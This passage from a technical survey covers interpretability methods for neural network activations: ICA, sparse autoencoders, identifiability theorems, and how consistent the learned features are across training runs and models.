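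In the experiment most relevant here, Yamagiwa and colleagues matched English words with their translations in five languages, using embeddings that other researchers had already aligned across languages. The best rotation between languages, learned from known translations, ranked the right word first 78.4% of the time. This fell to 20.2% after they applied a different random rotation and scaling to each language's embeddings. ICA, fitted to each language separately, scored 43.3% both before and after. This stability is expected in theory, because whitening removes the scaling and ICA's search then removes the rotation. On embeddings that had not been aligned beforehand, ICA's accuracy was only about 19%, and the random transformations again changed it little.

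### ICA Lens

Early attempts to apply ICA to the activations of large language models were less successful, partly because standard FastICA often failed to converge. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied ICA successfully to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They fitted it separately to the residual stream after each layer, using one million activation vectors per layer, and changed the usual procedure in three ways.

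First, they divided each activation vector by its length before centring, so that a few very long vectors couldn't dominate the fit. Second, they relaxed the stopping rule. FastICA normally accepts a result only when every direction has almost stopped changing, so a single unstable direction can make the whole layer fail. If a layer failed this test, they accepted it when 95% of the directions had settled, and flagged the others as unstable. Third, if a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again.

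The first two changes together raised the number of accepted GPT-2 layers from 2 of 12 to 10. Normalising the lengths alone raised it to 8, and relaxing the rule alone raised it to 6.

Rotating the activations before or after dividing them by their length gives the same result, because rotation preserves length. But the divided vectors are no longer linear mixtures of the original sources, so Comon's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. Neither does the guarantee that two networks related by a linear map will give the same components.

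#### What people saw in the components

The researchers drew 50 settled components at random from each model, and annotators tried to describe what each one responded to. The annotators read the texts with the highest scores, then wrote prompts that should activate the component and similar ones that shouldn't. One component in GPT-2 scored −22.4 at "after" in "I went outside to play after I finished my homework". Replacing "after" with "when" changed the score to −1.0.

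The annotators labeled 142 of the 150 components and were highly confident in 127 of those labels. A second expert tested the 127 with new prompts and found 121 supported and 6 partly supported. The labels ranged from single words and punctuation marks to video-game discussions and references to one of two recently mentioned alternatives.

These numbers lack a rotation control. The annotators labelled only ICA components, so we don't know how many random directions would have received a confident label under the same procedure. Liu and Han did run controls using kurtosis, and found that random directions were close to Gaussian in every model while ICA's directions were far from it. But ICA maximises non-Gaussianity, so this mostly confirms that the search worked.

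The annotation table contains a partial check. Ten of the 150 components had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, and only one of them received a high-confidence label, compared with 126 of the other 140. We would expect this if ICA's axes are arbitrary wherever the activations are nearly Gaussian. However, the high-kurtosis components may also have been easier to label, because they usually needed less surrounding text to activate, and a component that responds to one word is easier to label than one that depends on a whole paragraph.

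#### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Public sparse autoencoders for the same models gave directions that were less Gaussian than random ones but more Gaussian than ICA's. Autoencoder training doesn't reward non-Gaussianity, so this is better evidence that non-Gaussian directions tend to correspond to useful features.

Two benchmark tests compared the methods. In sparse probing, a classifier has to recognise a concept from a few selected coordinates. ICA performed about as well as the sparse autoencoders and consistently better than principal component analysis. In targeted probe perturbation, the deletion test from the previous section, ICA did better than the sparse autoencoders when the test removed a small or moderate number of coordinates, but they matched or outperformed it when the test removed many. Sparse autoencoders have much larger dictionaries, so the same number of coordinates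 is a far smaller share of the dictionary.

The two methods found directions that only partly matched. For each ICA component, Liu and Han looked for the sparse autoencoder feature with the most similar direction. Among the annotated components, the best match typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.43, with a range of 0.08 to 0.75. In each model, the component with the weakest match had a similarity of 0.08 to 0.10, and its matching feature was inactive on the text that most activated the component. Liu and Han recommend ICA as a quick first look at a layer before spending compute on a larger dictionary.

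### Dependence that remains after fitting

ICA minimises dependence between components but can't always remove it. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, 2024) measures the remaining dependence in word embeddings as the average of Sᵢ²Sⱼ², where Sᵢ and Sⱼ are two whitened components. This average is 1 when the components are independent.

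The measure of dependence was 1.93 for a component about dishes and another about beer, even though the two were uncorrelated. It was 0.99 for the dishes component and one about statesmen and astronomers. A language model judged strongly dependent components to be related in meaning much more often than weakly dependent ones. Some of the dependence comes from words that belong to both themes. For example, "ribose" has large values on a component about DNA and another about acids.

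Oyama and colleagues treat the remaining dependence as useful information about how topics relate. It is a problem for identifying axes, because the uniqueness theorem requires independent coordinates and no rotation of these embeddings gives them. FastICA will still return a rotation, possibly a repeatable one, but the theorem no longer guarantees that its axes are the features.

ICA can even choose axes that are clearly wrong. In the previous section's four-point data, exactly one of two features is active in each input. Total correlation is lowest along axes at 45 degrees to the features, so ICA mixes them. ICA avoids this mistake when both features are usually absent. With kurtosis as the score, for example, it chooses the features' own axes when more than half of the inputs contain neither feature.

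### ICA always returns some axes

The algorithm produces a set of axes for any data, including pure noise, and in a small sample those axes can look meaningful. Suppose we whiten Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions and choose the direction that points at one of the inputs. That input has a value of about √768, or 28, along this direction, while the others have ordinary values. With 10,000 inputs, this single value raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 61, but with a million inputs the kurtosis rises to only about 3.6. The ln cosh score is less sensitive to single inputs, but it can also be high by chance in a small sample.

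Two quick checks would catch this. One is to fit ICA to Gaussian noise with the same covariance and number of inputs as the activations, and compare the scores. The other is to measure each component's kurtosis on inputs not used in the fit.

### At most one component per dimension

A rotated basis of a d-dimensional space has d axes, so ICA can return at most d components. If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, ICA must miss some of them.

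The only direct test here is a small one from a personal blog. *Towards a Probabilistic Disentanglement of Transformer Activations Part 2* (March 2024) describes artificial activations that packed 512 known features into 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. The score was the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its best match among the recovered directions. ICA scored 0.17, the same as principal component analysis, while K-means cluster centres scored 0.56. When some features tended to occur together, ICA scored 0.19. Random directions would score roughly 0.18 to 0.20, so ICA recovered essentially nothing.

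Having too few components can't fully explain a score that low, because 256 axes could in principle still match some of the 512 features. If all the features are equally common, the whitened direction that best reads one of them gets, on average, half its variance from that feature, since there are half as many dimensions as features. It therefore keeps about a quarter of the feature's excess kurtosis, while a random direction keeps less than 1%, so a search for non-Gaussian directions should still be able to find the features. However, some features in the blog's data were much rarer than others, which could have lowered the score, as could a poor fit. The test is a reason to be cautious about using ICA on layers with superposition, but one experiment with one implementation can't show that ICA always fails there.

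## Recovering more features than there are dimensions

To separate 4,096 features in a layer with 768 neurons, researchers need a dictionary, which here is a list of more directions than the layer has dimensions. Let D be the matrix whose columns are these directions, and let the code z list the strengths at which they combine to give an activation vector x. If the equation Dz = x has any solution, it has infinitely many, because at least 3,328 of the strengths are free to vary. Dictionary learning chooses among the solutions by assuming that each activation vector contains only a few features.

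### From dictionary learning to the sparse autoencoder

In the version that Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, analyses, the task is to find the directions, the codes and an offset b that minimise the average of

|Dz + b − x|² + 2λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_K),

where K is the number of directions and no entry of z may be negative. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the entries, and λ sets its weight. Every column of D must have length 1, since otherwise doubling the columns and halving the codes would lower the penalty for free.

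Classical methods search for the best code for each activation vector separately, update the dictionary, and repeat. That is too slow for hundreds of millions of vectors. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with an encoder, usually a weight matrix followed by a ReLU or a Top-K rule. The encoder computes each code in one pass but may miss the best one.

Rotating the activations also rotates the directions an SAE finds, as it does for a VAE trained on stored activations, so finding those directions doesn't show whether features align with the layer's neurons. The SAE's sparsity penalty, however, depends on which axes the code uses.

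### How sparsity reacts to a rotation

Turning the code (1, 0) by 45 degrees raises its L1 norm from 1 to 1.41 but leaves its squared length unchanged. For a turn of θ between 0 and 90 degrees, the L1 norm is cos θ + sin θ, which rises steeply at first. A 5-degree turn raises it to 1.08, a fifth of the way to its maximum at 45 degrees.

This works when features fire one at a time. Suppose instead that two perpendicular features of size 1 sometimes fire together, and let q be the share of active inputs on which both fire. On the true axes, the L1 norm is 1 for a lone feature and 2 for a pair, so the average is 1 + q. On axes rotated by 45 degrees, a lone feature has an L1 norm of √2, or about 1.41. The pair (1, 1) has length √2 and lies on one of the rotated axes, so its L1 norm is also √2. The rotated axes therefore give a lower average when q exceeds √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

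| Input | True axes | Axes turned by 45 degrees | True axes plus a direction for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature alone | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Both features | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Average | 1 + q | 1.41 | 1 + 0.41q |

If the features are independent and each is present on a fraction p of inputs, then q = p/(2 − p). The turned axes do better only if p is above about 0.59, so this mistake doesn't happen with rare, independent features, but it can happen with rare features that nearly always appear together.

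The last column is more worrying for SAEs, which usually have spare directions. Adding a third direction for the pair gives a lower L1 penalty than using the true axes alone whenever q is above zero. The penalty therefore favors dictionaries with separate entries for common combinations.

### Composed features in a toy model

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested this on a case with a known answer, following an argument by Demian Till. Their data had two sets of two features, like two colours and two shapes, and each input contained one feature from each set. A small network stored the four features in two dimensions, with the two colours pointing in opposite directions along one line and the two shapes pointing in opposite directions along a perpendicular line.

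SAEs trained on these activations mostly learned the four diagonals, one for each combination, at every learning rate and penalty weight tried. When the two active features always had equal strength, only one of the five SAEs in the main example found any true features. That version of the test isn't quite fair, because every activation vector lies exactly on a diagonal, and four diagonals are arguably the better description of the data.

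The second version is more convincing. The strengths varied independently, so the activations filled a square, and the SAEs learned the diagonals even more consistently. The L1 penalty explains this, because it averages 1.00 on the true axes and 0.94 on the diagonals when the strengths are uniform between 0 and 1.

In a third version, 75% of inputs contained a single feature. More SAEs found true features, but not reliably. By the same calculation, the penalty is now 0.63 for the true axes and 0.77 for the diagonals. Because the true axes have the lower penalty, the remaining failures need another explanation. Training may have converged to a poor solution.

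Anders and colleagues also tried penalising the cosine similarity between directions, but this didn't help. The four diagonals make the same angles with one another as the four true directions, so both sets receive the same penalty.

### Broad features that split

Many features in language imply other features. Suppose "dog" is active only when "animal" is, and their directions are perpendicular. On a dog input, using both directions gives a sparsity penalty of 2, while using one combined direction gives 1.41. The SAE lowers its penalty by using the combined direction for dogs, which leaves its "animal" direction inactive on them. Researchers call this feature absorption. In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small SAE becomes several narrower features in a larger one. Dorrell gives the example of a feature for base64 text, which split into features for its digits, its letters and its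 ASCII content.

Dorrell derives a condition that any locally optimal dictionary must meet, which relates the angles between feature directions to the values the other features take when one is off. It implies that no feature in an optimal dictionary is active only when another is. A "dog" feature that is active only when an "animal" feature is active violates this, so an SAE will tend to split or absorb the pair even if the network represents both. Features easily meet the condition if the others can still take their full range of values when one is off, which resembles the condition for energy-saving neurons.

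Dorrell also shows that, in the limit of a very wide dictionary, the best solution gives every ray of data its own direction. The features an SAE finds therefore depend partly on the size the researcher chose, so a larger SAE is not simply a more accurate one.

### When a code is unique

Suppose for now that the dictionary is known. Under what conditions does an activation vector have only one code with at most m active features?

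The spark condition from Zhou and Klindt's sparse-recovery theorem gives an exact answer: no set of 2m or fewer columns may be linearly dependent. If two different codes gave the same vector, then D(z − z′) would be zero, and z − z′ has at most 2m nonzero entries. This is impossible if

spark(D) > 2m.

However, *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) points out that computing the spark is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for large dictionaries. The condition also doesn't account for noise. Nearly dependent columns still count as independent, even though a tiny error could then change the code completely.

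Coherence, the largest absolute dot product between two different dictionary columns, is easy to compute and gives the uniqueness bound that Miller and colleagues relied on. The bound is weak for large dictionaries. Any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions have a coherence of at least about 0.033, so the bound can guarantee uniqueness for at most 15 active features, while SAEs of that size often use 40.

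The restricted isometry property looks at whole groups of columns. It holds at level δ if

(1 − δ)|z|² ≤ |Dz|² ≤ (1 + δ)|z|²

for every code with a given number of active features, so that any small group of directions is nearly orthogonal. If it holds for 2m active features with δ below 1, codes with m features are unique. It also limits the damage from noise, because two codes whose activation vectors differ by ε can differ by at most ε/√(1 − δ). But there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 columns out of 4,096, so nobody can check them all.

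When the dictionary has to be learned too, the data must also show each feature at different strengths and with different combinations of other features. If two features always fire together in the same proportion, only their sum reaches the layer, and no method can recover the two directions.

### Agreement between two sparse autoencoders

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid assuming that true features exist. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if any two training runs on unlimited data agree, up to a signed permutation Π, on both the codes and the dictionary:

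|f(x) − Πf′(x)| ≤ ε_z and |D − D′Πᵀ| ≤ ε_D,

where f and f′ are the two encoders. This is statistical identifiability, so two runs that agree may still share a mistake, such as the diagonals in the toy model.

#### The same dictionary with different codes

Agreement on the dictionary doesn't guarantee agreement on the codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, every encoder has an alternative with the same error bound that activates different features on some inputs.

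Their construction can be shown in a plane with the feature directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation vector (1, 1) is the sum of the first two directions. It is also 0.75 times the sum of the last two, up to rounding. Both codes use two features and reconstruct the vector exactly, so a Top-K SAE's objective is the same for both. An L1 penalty would favor the second code, whose coefficients sum to 1.49 instead of 2.

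The proof uses an extreme dictionary whose directions all lie in a k-dimensional subspace, where k is the number of active features. The theorem shows that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. It doesn't show how often real dictionaries have this problem, which has to be measured.

#### The approximate isometry condition

Nobody can check every group of columns, so Nelson and colleagues check only the groups that occur. Their approximate restricted isometry property requires the inequality above to hold for every code that uses only features active on at least one of two inputs.

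They then prove that two SAEs nearly agree on both dictionary and codes if they meet this condition and have small reconstruction errors. The data must be bounded and must also vary in two ways:

- For every feature, some pair of inputs has that feature in common and no other.
- Within each set of features that fire together, the strengths vary in all k dimensions.

The case k = 2 illustrates the proof. The activations fill part of one plane when features 1 and 2 fire, and part of another when features 1 and 3 fire. These planes meet in a line along the direction of feature 1. A second SAE that reconstructs the same activations must have planes in almost the same positions, so they meet in almost the same line.

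After the paper was accepted, the researchers formalised the argument in the proof checker Lean with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and found that their original condition on the strengths was too weak. The examples that determine a plane in the first SAE must also share one set of active features in the second. They strengthened the condition and used Lean to verify the explicit error bounds. Their proof that the new condition guarantees such examples exist is still an ordinary written one, not checked in Lean.

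The theorem applies only if the reconstruction error is far smaller than real SAEs achieve. For unit-length activations and k = 40, the error can be at most 0.0066, even if the directions that fire together are orthogonal. In the experiments on a language model, the lowest mean squared error was 0.148, which corresponds to an error of about 0.38. The theorem shows which properties should help two runs agree, but it doesn't guarantee that these SAEs will.

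### The identifiable sparse autoencoder

Nelson and colleagues change the standard Top-K SAE in three steps.

The first lets codes be negative by keeping the k values largest in magnitude, with their signs. An ordinary SAE needs two opposite entries, d and −d, to represent a direction whose coefficient can be positive or negative, and opposite entries have the highest possible coherence.

The second adds a penalty on the isometry condition. For each input, it takes the 2k directions with the largest values before selection, computes the matrix G of their dot products, and penalises

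tr(G²)/2k − 1,

which is the average squared dot product between two different directions, multiplied by 2k − 1. It is zero when they are all perpendicular. For random directions in 768 dimensions with k = 40, it would be about 79/768, or 0.103. The researchers call the SAE with both changes iSAE.

The third change replaces the one-pass encoder with five passes, each correcting the code from the previous one. This version is called iSAE-ME.

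#### Results on artificial data

The first tests used 4,096 known random directions in 768 dimensions. The standard SAE recovered them poorly. Matched directions from two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.61, and the sets of active features overlapped by only 0.11 on the measure Baker and Li used. Allowing signs raised these figures to 0.94 and 0.49. With the five-pass encoder, they reached 0.999 and 0.997, and the error fell to almost zero.

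Part of the first gain comes from the researchers' choice to use both positive and negative values in the artificial codes. An SAE with non-negative activations would have needed twice as many directions to represent these codes.

They also ran a greedy search, orthogonal matching pursuit, on the learned dictionaries. With signed codes, the search gave an overlap of 0.91 between runs, compared with 0.49 for the SAE's own encoder. The dictionaries were therefore good, and the low overlap came from the SAE's one-pass encoder.

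#### Results on real activations

The gains were smaller and less consistent on activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160M and from DINOv2, an image model. All the SAEs had 4,096 directions and kept 40.

| Model and SAE | Squared error | Similarity of dictionaries | Overlap of active sets | Difference between codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, standard Top-K | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.492 |
| Pythia, signed Top-K | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.212 |
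| Pythia, iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.256 |
| Pythia, iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.297 |
| DINOv2, standard Top-K | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.442 |
| DINOv2, signed Top-K | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.424 |
| DINOv2, iSAE | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.372 |
| DINOv2, iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.451 |

No version beats the standard SAE on both reconstruction error and the overlap between runs' active features. On Pythia, allowing signs improved stability the most. An overlap of 0.398 means that two runs share about 23 of their 40 active features, and 0.631 means about 31. The isometry penalty then lowered the overlap on Pythia and raised it on DINOv2. The five-pass encoder had the lowest error on both models but also the lowest overlap, which Nelson and colleagues attribute to optimisation difficulties.

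Still, iSAE-ME's codes on Pythia differ less in size between runs than the standard SAE's, though slightly fewer of its active features match. The features that change may be mostly weak ones.

The greedy search gives better evidence for the isometry condition. On Pythia, the penalty lowered the isometry measure from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the value for random directions. The dictionaries became slightly less similar between runs, but the overlap of the codes found by the search rose from 0.398 to 0.472. This fits the claim that stable codes need a dictionary that is both stable and well-conditioned.

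Greater stability didn't clearly make the features more useful. Accuracy at recognising known concepts was between 0.906 and 0.909 for all four versions. The standard SAE scored highest on removing spurious correlations, at 0.381, and iSAE-ME scored lowest, at 0.293.

### A recovery theorem that assumes true features

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, do assume that true features exist. In their model, each activation vector is a sum h₁v₁ + … + hₙvₙ with non-negative strengths, and four conditions hold:

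- Each input has at most s active features, where s stays fixed as n grows.
- A feature that is present has, on average, a strength that isn't negligible.
- Among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature is far below 1/√n.
- The cosine similarities between different features are close to zero.

Under these conditions, the smallest set of features that explains the data is unique, apart from order, scale and a small error. Any other dictionary that meets the conditions either matches it or splits some of its features into parts. The theorem needs no assumption about how many features there are.

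The third condition is the hardest for language to meet. With 10,000 features, it limits co-occurrence to 1%, but "dog" always appears with "animal". Even a feature unrelated to all the others breaks the condition if it is present on 10% of inputs. In an artificial test with 256 features in 48 dimensions, the share of features recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 6%, so the limit seems to matter for the training method as well as for the proof.

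#### Training that provably finds the features

Because a unique answer is of little use if training doesn't reach it, Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified training method finds every feature, with high probability, in a fixed number of steps. The method controls how often each SAE neuron fires. The practical version lowers the bias of a neuron that fires more often than its target and raises the bias of one that almost never fires. Groups of neurons have different targets, so that some can specialise in common features and others in rare ones.

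The proof adds strong assumptions. The feature directions must be random Gaussian vectors, the features must be about equally common, and the SAE's output must be so small that its neurons learn independently of one another. It also needs a very wide SAE, with roughly a million neurons per feature if every input has three equally strong features and each neuron fires on 1% of inputs. The paper's experiments on artificial data needed at most about three neurons per feature, because neurons that interact tend not to learn the same feature.

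The practical version reconstructed activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model, about as well as a Top-K SAE at the same sparsity, and its features were more consistent across three random seeds. SAEs with an L1 penalty had even more consistent features in three of four comparisons. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to verify on real data that the true features are nearly perpendicular.

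### Features that shrink or vanish

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They study an SAE that has no biases and uses the same weights to encode and decode. They argue that its best solution copies the true feature directions but can still get the features' strengths wrong.

In the first example, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has its own axis, while the other two point in opposite directions along a second axis. The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second feature, which is the strongest, appears weaker than the first, and the third disappears. In the second example, three features in a plane lie 120 degrees apart, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

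These two failures have different causes. In the first example, only the difference between the opposing features' strengths, 0.2, reaches the layer, so no method could recover the original strengths from the activations. In the second, the code (0.4, 0.2, 0) reproduces the activation vector exactly with two features. The one-pass encoder misses this code, but a better encoder would find it.

#### Recovery under extreme sparsity

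Cui and colleagues prove that the problem goes away when features are so rare that an active input almost always contains just one, provided that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. The second requirement is severe because at most 2N directions can satisfy it in N dimensions. A layer of 768 neurons could therefore hold no more than 1,536 features. Cui and colleagues note that Top-K SAEs can tolerate some positive dot products.

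They also state that the solution is unique, up to order, when the SAE has exactly as many directions as there are features. But the solution is not unique in at least one case that the theorem covers, which is four features in a plane that point along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), as in the toy model. An SAE with its four directions on the diagonals reconstructs (1, 0) with no error, as about 0.71 times one diagonal plus about 0.71 times another. SAEs with the four directions rotated to any other angle also reconstruct the features with no error.

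Rotation does not change the loss in these theorems because that loss measures only reconstruction. A ReLU lets the SAE represent both signs of each axis, so any rotated set of axes works equally well. An L1 penalty, or a rule that keeps only one value, would again favor the true directions when features fire alone.

#### Weighting the reconstruction error

As a remedy, Cui and colleagues give less weight to the reconstruction error in coordinates of the activation vector that seem to mix many features. They treat higher variance as a rough sign that a coordinate mixes fewer features. Across the 12 layers of Pythia-160M, this weighting raised an automatic interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The score measures how well a language model can predict a feature's activity from a written description.

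Unlike the ordinary SAE loss, the weighted loss depends on the layer's own axes. In a residual stream, the coordinates with the highest variance may be the outliers described earlier, which perhaps carry no meaningful feature. Repeating the experiment on a rotated copy of the activations would show whether the gain comes from the axes or from something else about the weighting.

### Which assumptions researchers can check

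Researchers can measure a learned dictionary and its codes directly, but they can't check assumptions about the true features this way, because nobody has a list of those features.

| Assumption | Can it be checked on real activations? |
|---|---|
| Small reconstruction error | Yes, on a sample, though the agreement theorem needs a bound for every input |
| Low coherence of the learned dictionary | Yes, by comparing every pair of directions |
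| Spark above 2k, or restricted isometry for all codes | No, there are far too many groups of directions |
| Approximate isometry on features that fire together | Yes, by sampling pairs of inputs, but the theorem needs the worst case and the published measure is an average |
| Every feature appears in varied company | Partly, by counting which learned features fire together |
| Strengths vary in all k dimensions within each active set | Hardly, because the same set of 40 features may never occur twice in a sample |
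| True features are sparse, rarely co-occur and are nearly perpendicular | No |
| Activations are sums of feature directions | Not directly, since low error shows only that a sum fits |

Learned features can't replace the true ones in these checks. In the toy model, the learned diagonals fire alone whenever the two strengths are equal, so they look sparser than the features that generated the data.

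Dorrell's optimality condition is useful here because it involves only the learned directions and codes. Real SAEs satisfied it on their training dataset and increasingly violated it as the test data differed more from that dataset. Anyone who applies a public SAE trained on web text to, say, medical records should check the condition again on those records before treating the dictionary as a good description of their activations.

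## Testing whether the result repeats across runs and models

Researchers can check whether a method finds the same features twice, even without knowing the network's true features. To test the method itself, they can refit it to the same stored activations from a different random start. To test whether the features depend on one training run, they can train the whole network again and compare the two networks' features. This comparison needs an extra step because the two networks may represent the same features in rotated coordinates.

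### Matching two dictionaries

The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, so latent 12 in one run need not correspond to latent 12 in another. Two dictionaries with unit-length columns are equivalent if a signed permutation turns one into the other. To look for such a permutation, researchers calculate the cosine similarity between every column of one dictionary and every column of the other. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

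Matching latents between two runs by repeatedly taking the most similar remaining pair can miss the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose latent 1 has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with latents A and B in the other run, while latent 2 has similarities of 0.8 and 0.1. Pairing 1 with A first leaves 2 with B, for a total of 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm maximizes the total, so it pairs 1 with B and 2 with A, for a total of 1.6.

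Whether to ignore sign when comparing directions depends on the method. ICA can return a component pointing either way, so only the absolute similarity matters. A latent that can't be negative has a definite direction, so the opposite direction is a different feature.

Even unrelated dictionaries match slightly by chance. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with a given feature.

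### Refitting on the same activations

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained Top-K SAEs on Pythia-160M using the same data in the same order, varying only the random initial weights. They paired latents across SAEs once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings agreed and both similarities were at least 0.7.

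Two runs shared only 42% of their features. Runs of a larger SAE, with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents appeared in only one run. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its counterpart in another run had a similarity of only 0.10.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, were more optimistic. They scored agreement by the average absolute similarity of the paired decoder directions,

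(1/K) × max over pairings π of Σᵢ |dᵢ · d′_π(i)|,

where K is the number of latents. Top-K SAEs on Pythia-160M scored 0.80.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Output of a feedforward step | Residual stream |
| Latents | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million |
| Score | Share of latents that pass both encoder and decoder tests | Average decoder similarity |
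| Result | 42% | 0.80 |

The two results look further apart than they are because one is the share of pairs whose similarity reaches a threshold and the other is the average similarity. For example, four pairs with similarities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.69 and 0.66 average 0.80, but only half of them reach 0.7.

The choice of score can't explain the whole gap, though. In Paulo and Belrose's runs, similarity averaged 0.72 for latents whose two pairings agreed and 0.33 for the rest, so the overall average was also below 0.80. Their dictionary was twice as large, and they found that larger dictionaries overlap less. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement, so 0.80 is achievable but shouldn't be expected of an arbitrary SAE. The difference in training length should have narrowed the gap, since longer training increased the overlap.

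Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent across runs than Top-K SAEs, but Song and colleagues found the reverse. One likely reason is that many latents in Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs almost never fired, and these matched poorly.

### Features that fail to repeat

Rare features repeat less reliably. In Song and colleagues' runs, latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 with their counterparts, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent ones.

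The amount of training data also affects whether features repeat, and an SAE can reconstruct activations well with much less data than it needs to learn repeatable features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features strictly matched those from the full run after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the full run's at 5 million. They also prove that, as the data grow, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data converges to the same features as one trained on all of it. Two of the proof's assumptions are demanding: every best solution must have the same features, which more data can't ensure, and training must approach a best solution.

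When a feature fails to reappear, the new SAE may have missed that part of the activation space or represented it with different axes. To test which happens, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Deleting stable features damaged reconstruction far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. Longer training, on 10 billion tokens, reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

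They argue that many unstable features are different bases for the same subspace, and they built an artificial example in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had general directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The runs found the same plane but different directions within it, which is the rotation problem on a small scale.

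The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker. A subspace learned in one run described the unstable features of other runs well, but those features had an effective dimension about 60% that of the residual stream, and two subspaces that large overlap considerably by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their results don't show that every unstable feature arises this way.

### Aligning two networks with a rotation

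To compare separately trained networks, researchers run both on the same inputs and put the centred activation vectors in the rows of two matrices, A and B. The orthogonal Procrustes fit finds the rotation R that minimises

‖BR − A‖² = ‖B‖² + ‖A‖² − 2 tr(RᵀBᵀA).

A rotation can't change the first two terms, so the best R maximises the trace. Singular value decomposition writes BᵀA as USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with no negative entries. The trace is then the sum of the entries of S, each multiplied by a diagonal entry of the orthogonal matrix VᵀRᵀU. Those diagonal entries can't exceed 1, and they all equal 1 when

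R = UVᵀ.

Fitting the rotation takes a single calculation and no training. But a rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 adjustable angles, so researchers should fit it on many inputs and test it on different ones.

A close fit would be a stronger result than the linear-identifiability theorem predicts for last layers, since that theorem allows any invertible linear map.

### McCann's comparison of nine Pythia models

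In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) applied this method to nine copies of Pythia-70M trained from different random seeds and to a toy transformer with about 104,000 parameters that tracks nested brackets. McCann trained a separate SAE on each network's residual stream. Each Pythia SAE had 4,096 latents for a 512-dimensional stream.

McCann then applied the first network's SAE to the other networks' activations and measured explained variance. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average activation scores 0. A reconstruction as large as the centred activation vector but perpendicular to it scores −1, because its squared error is twice the variance.

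| Measurement | Toy transformers | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| Average best decoder match, before rotation | 0.89 | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Explained variance, SAE applied directly | Negative at every internal site | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance after one rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of latents' firing, before rotation | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Correlation of latents' firing, after rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

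The ranges cover different places in the networks, and the Pythia decoder matches come from the middle layers. The toy networks in the table shared fixed input and output weights, but recovery was almost as good in five others trained without shared weights.

McCann concludes that the networks compute the same function, but in coordinates that differ by a uniformly random rotation. In this account, the decoder directions match, but the encoder fails because its input comes from a rotated space.

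### Dictionaries that match too well

That account has a problem, because a decoder's output has to be in the same coordinates as its encoder's input. If the second network's activations are a rotated copy of the first's, its feature directions should be rotated too. However the original directions are arranged, a uniformly random rotation in 512 dimensions would leave a feature with a best match of about 0.16 among 4,096 columns, and rarely above 0.2. A random rotation therefore can't explain an average match above 0.9 before alignment.

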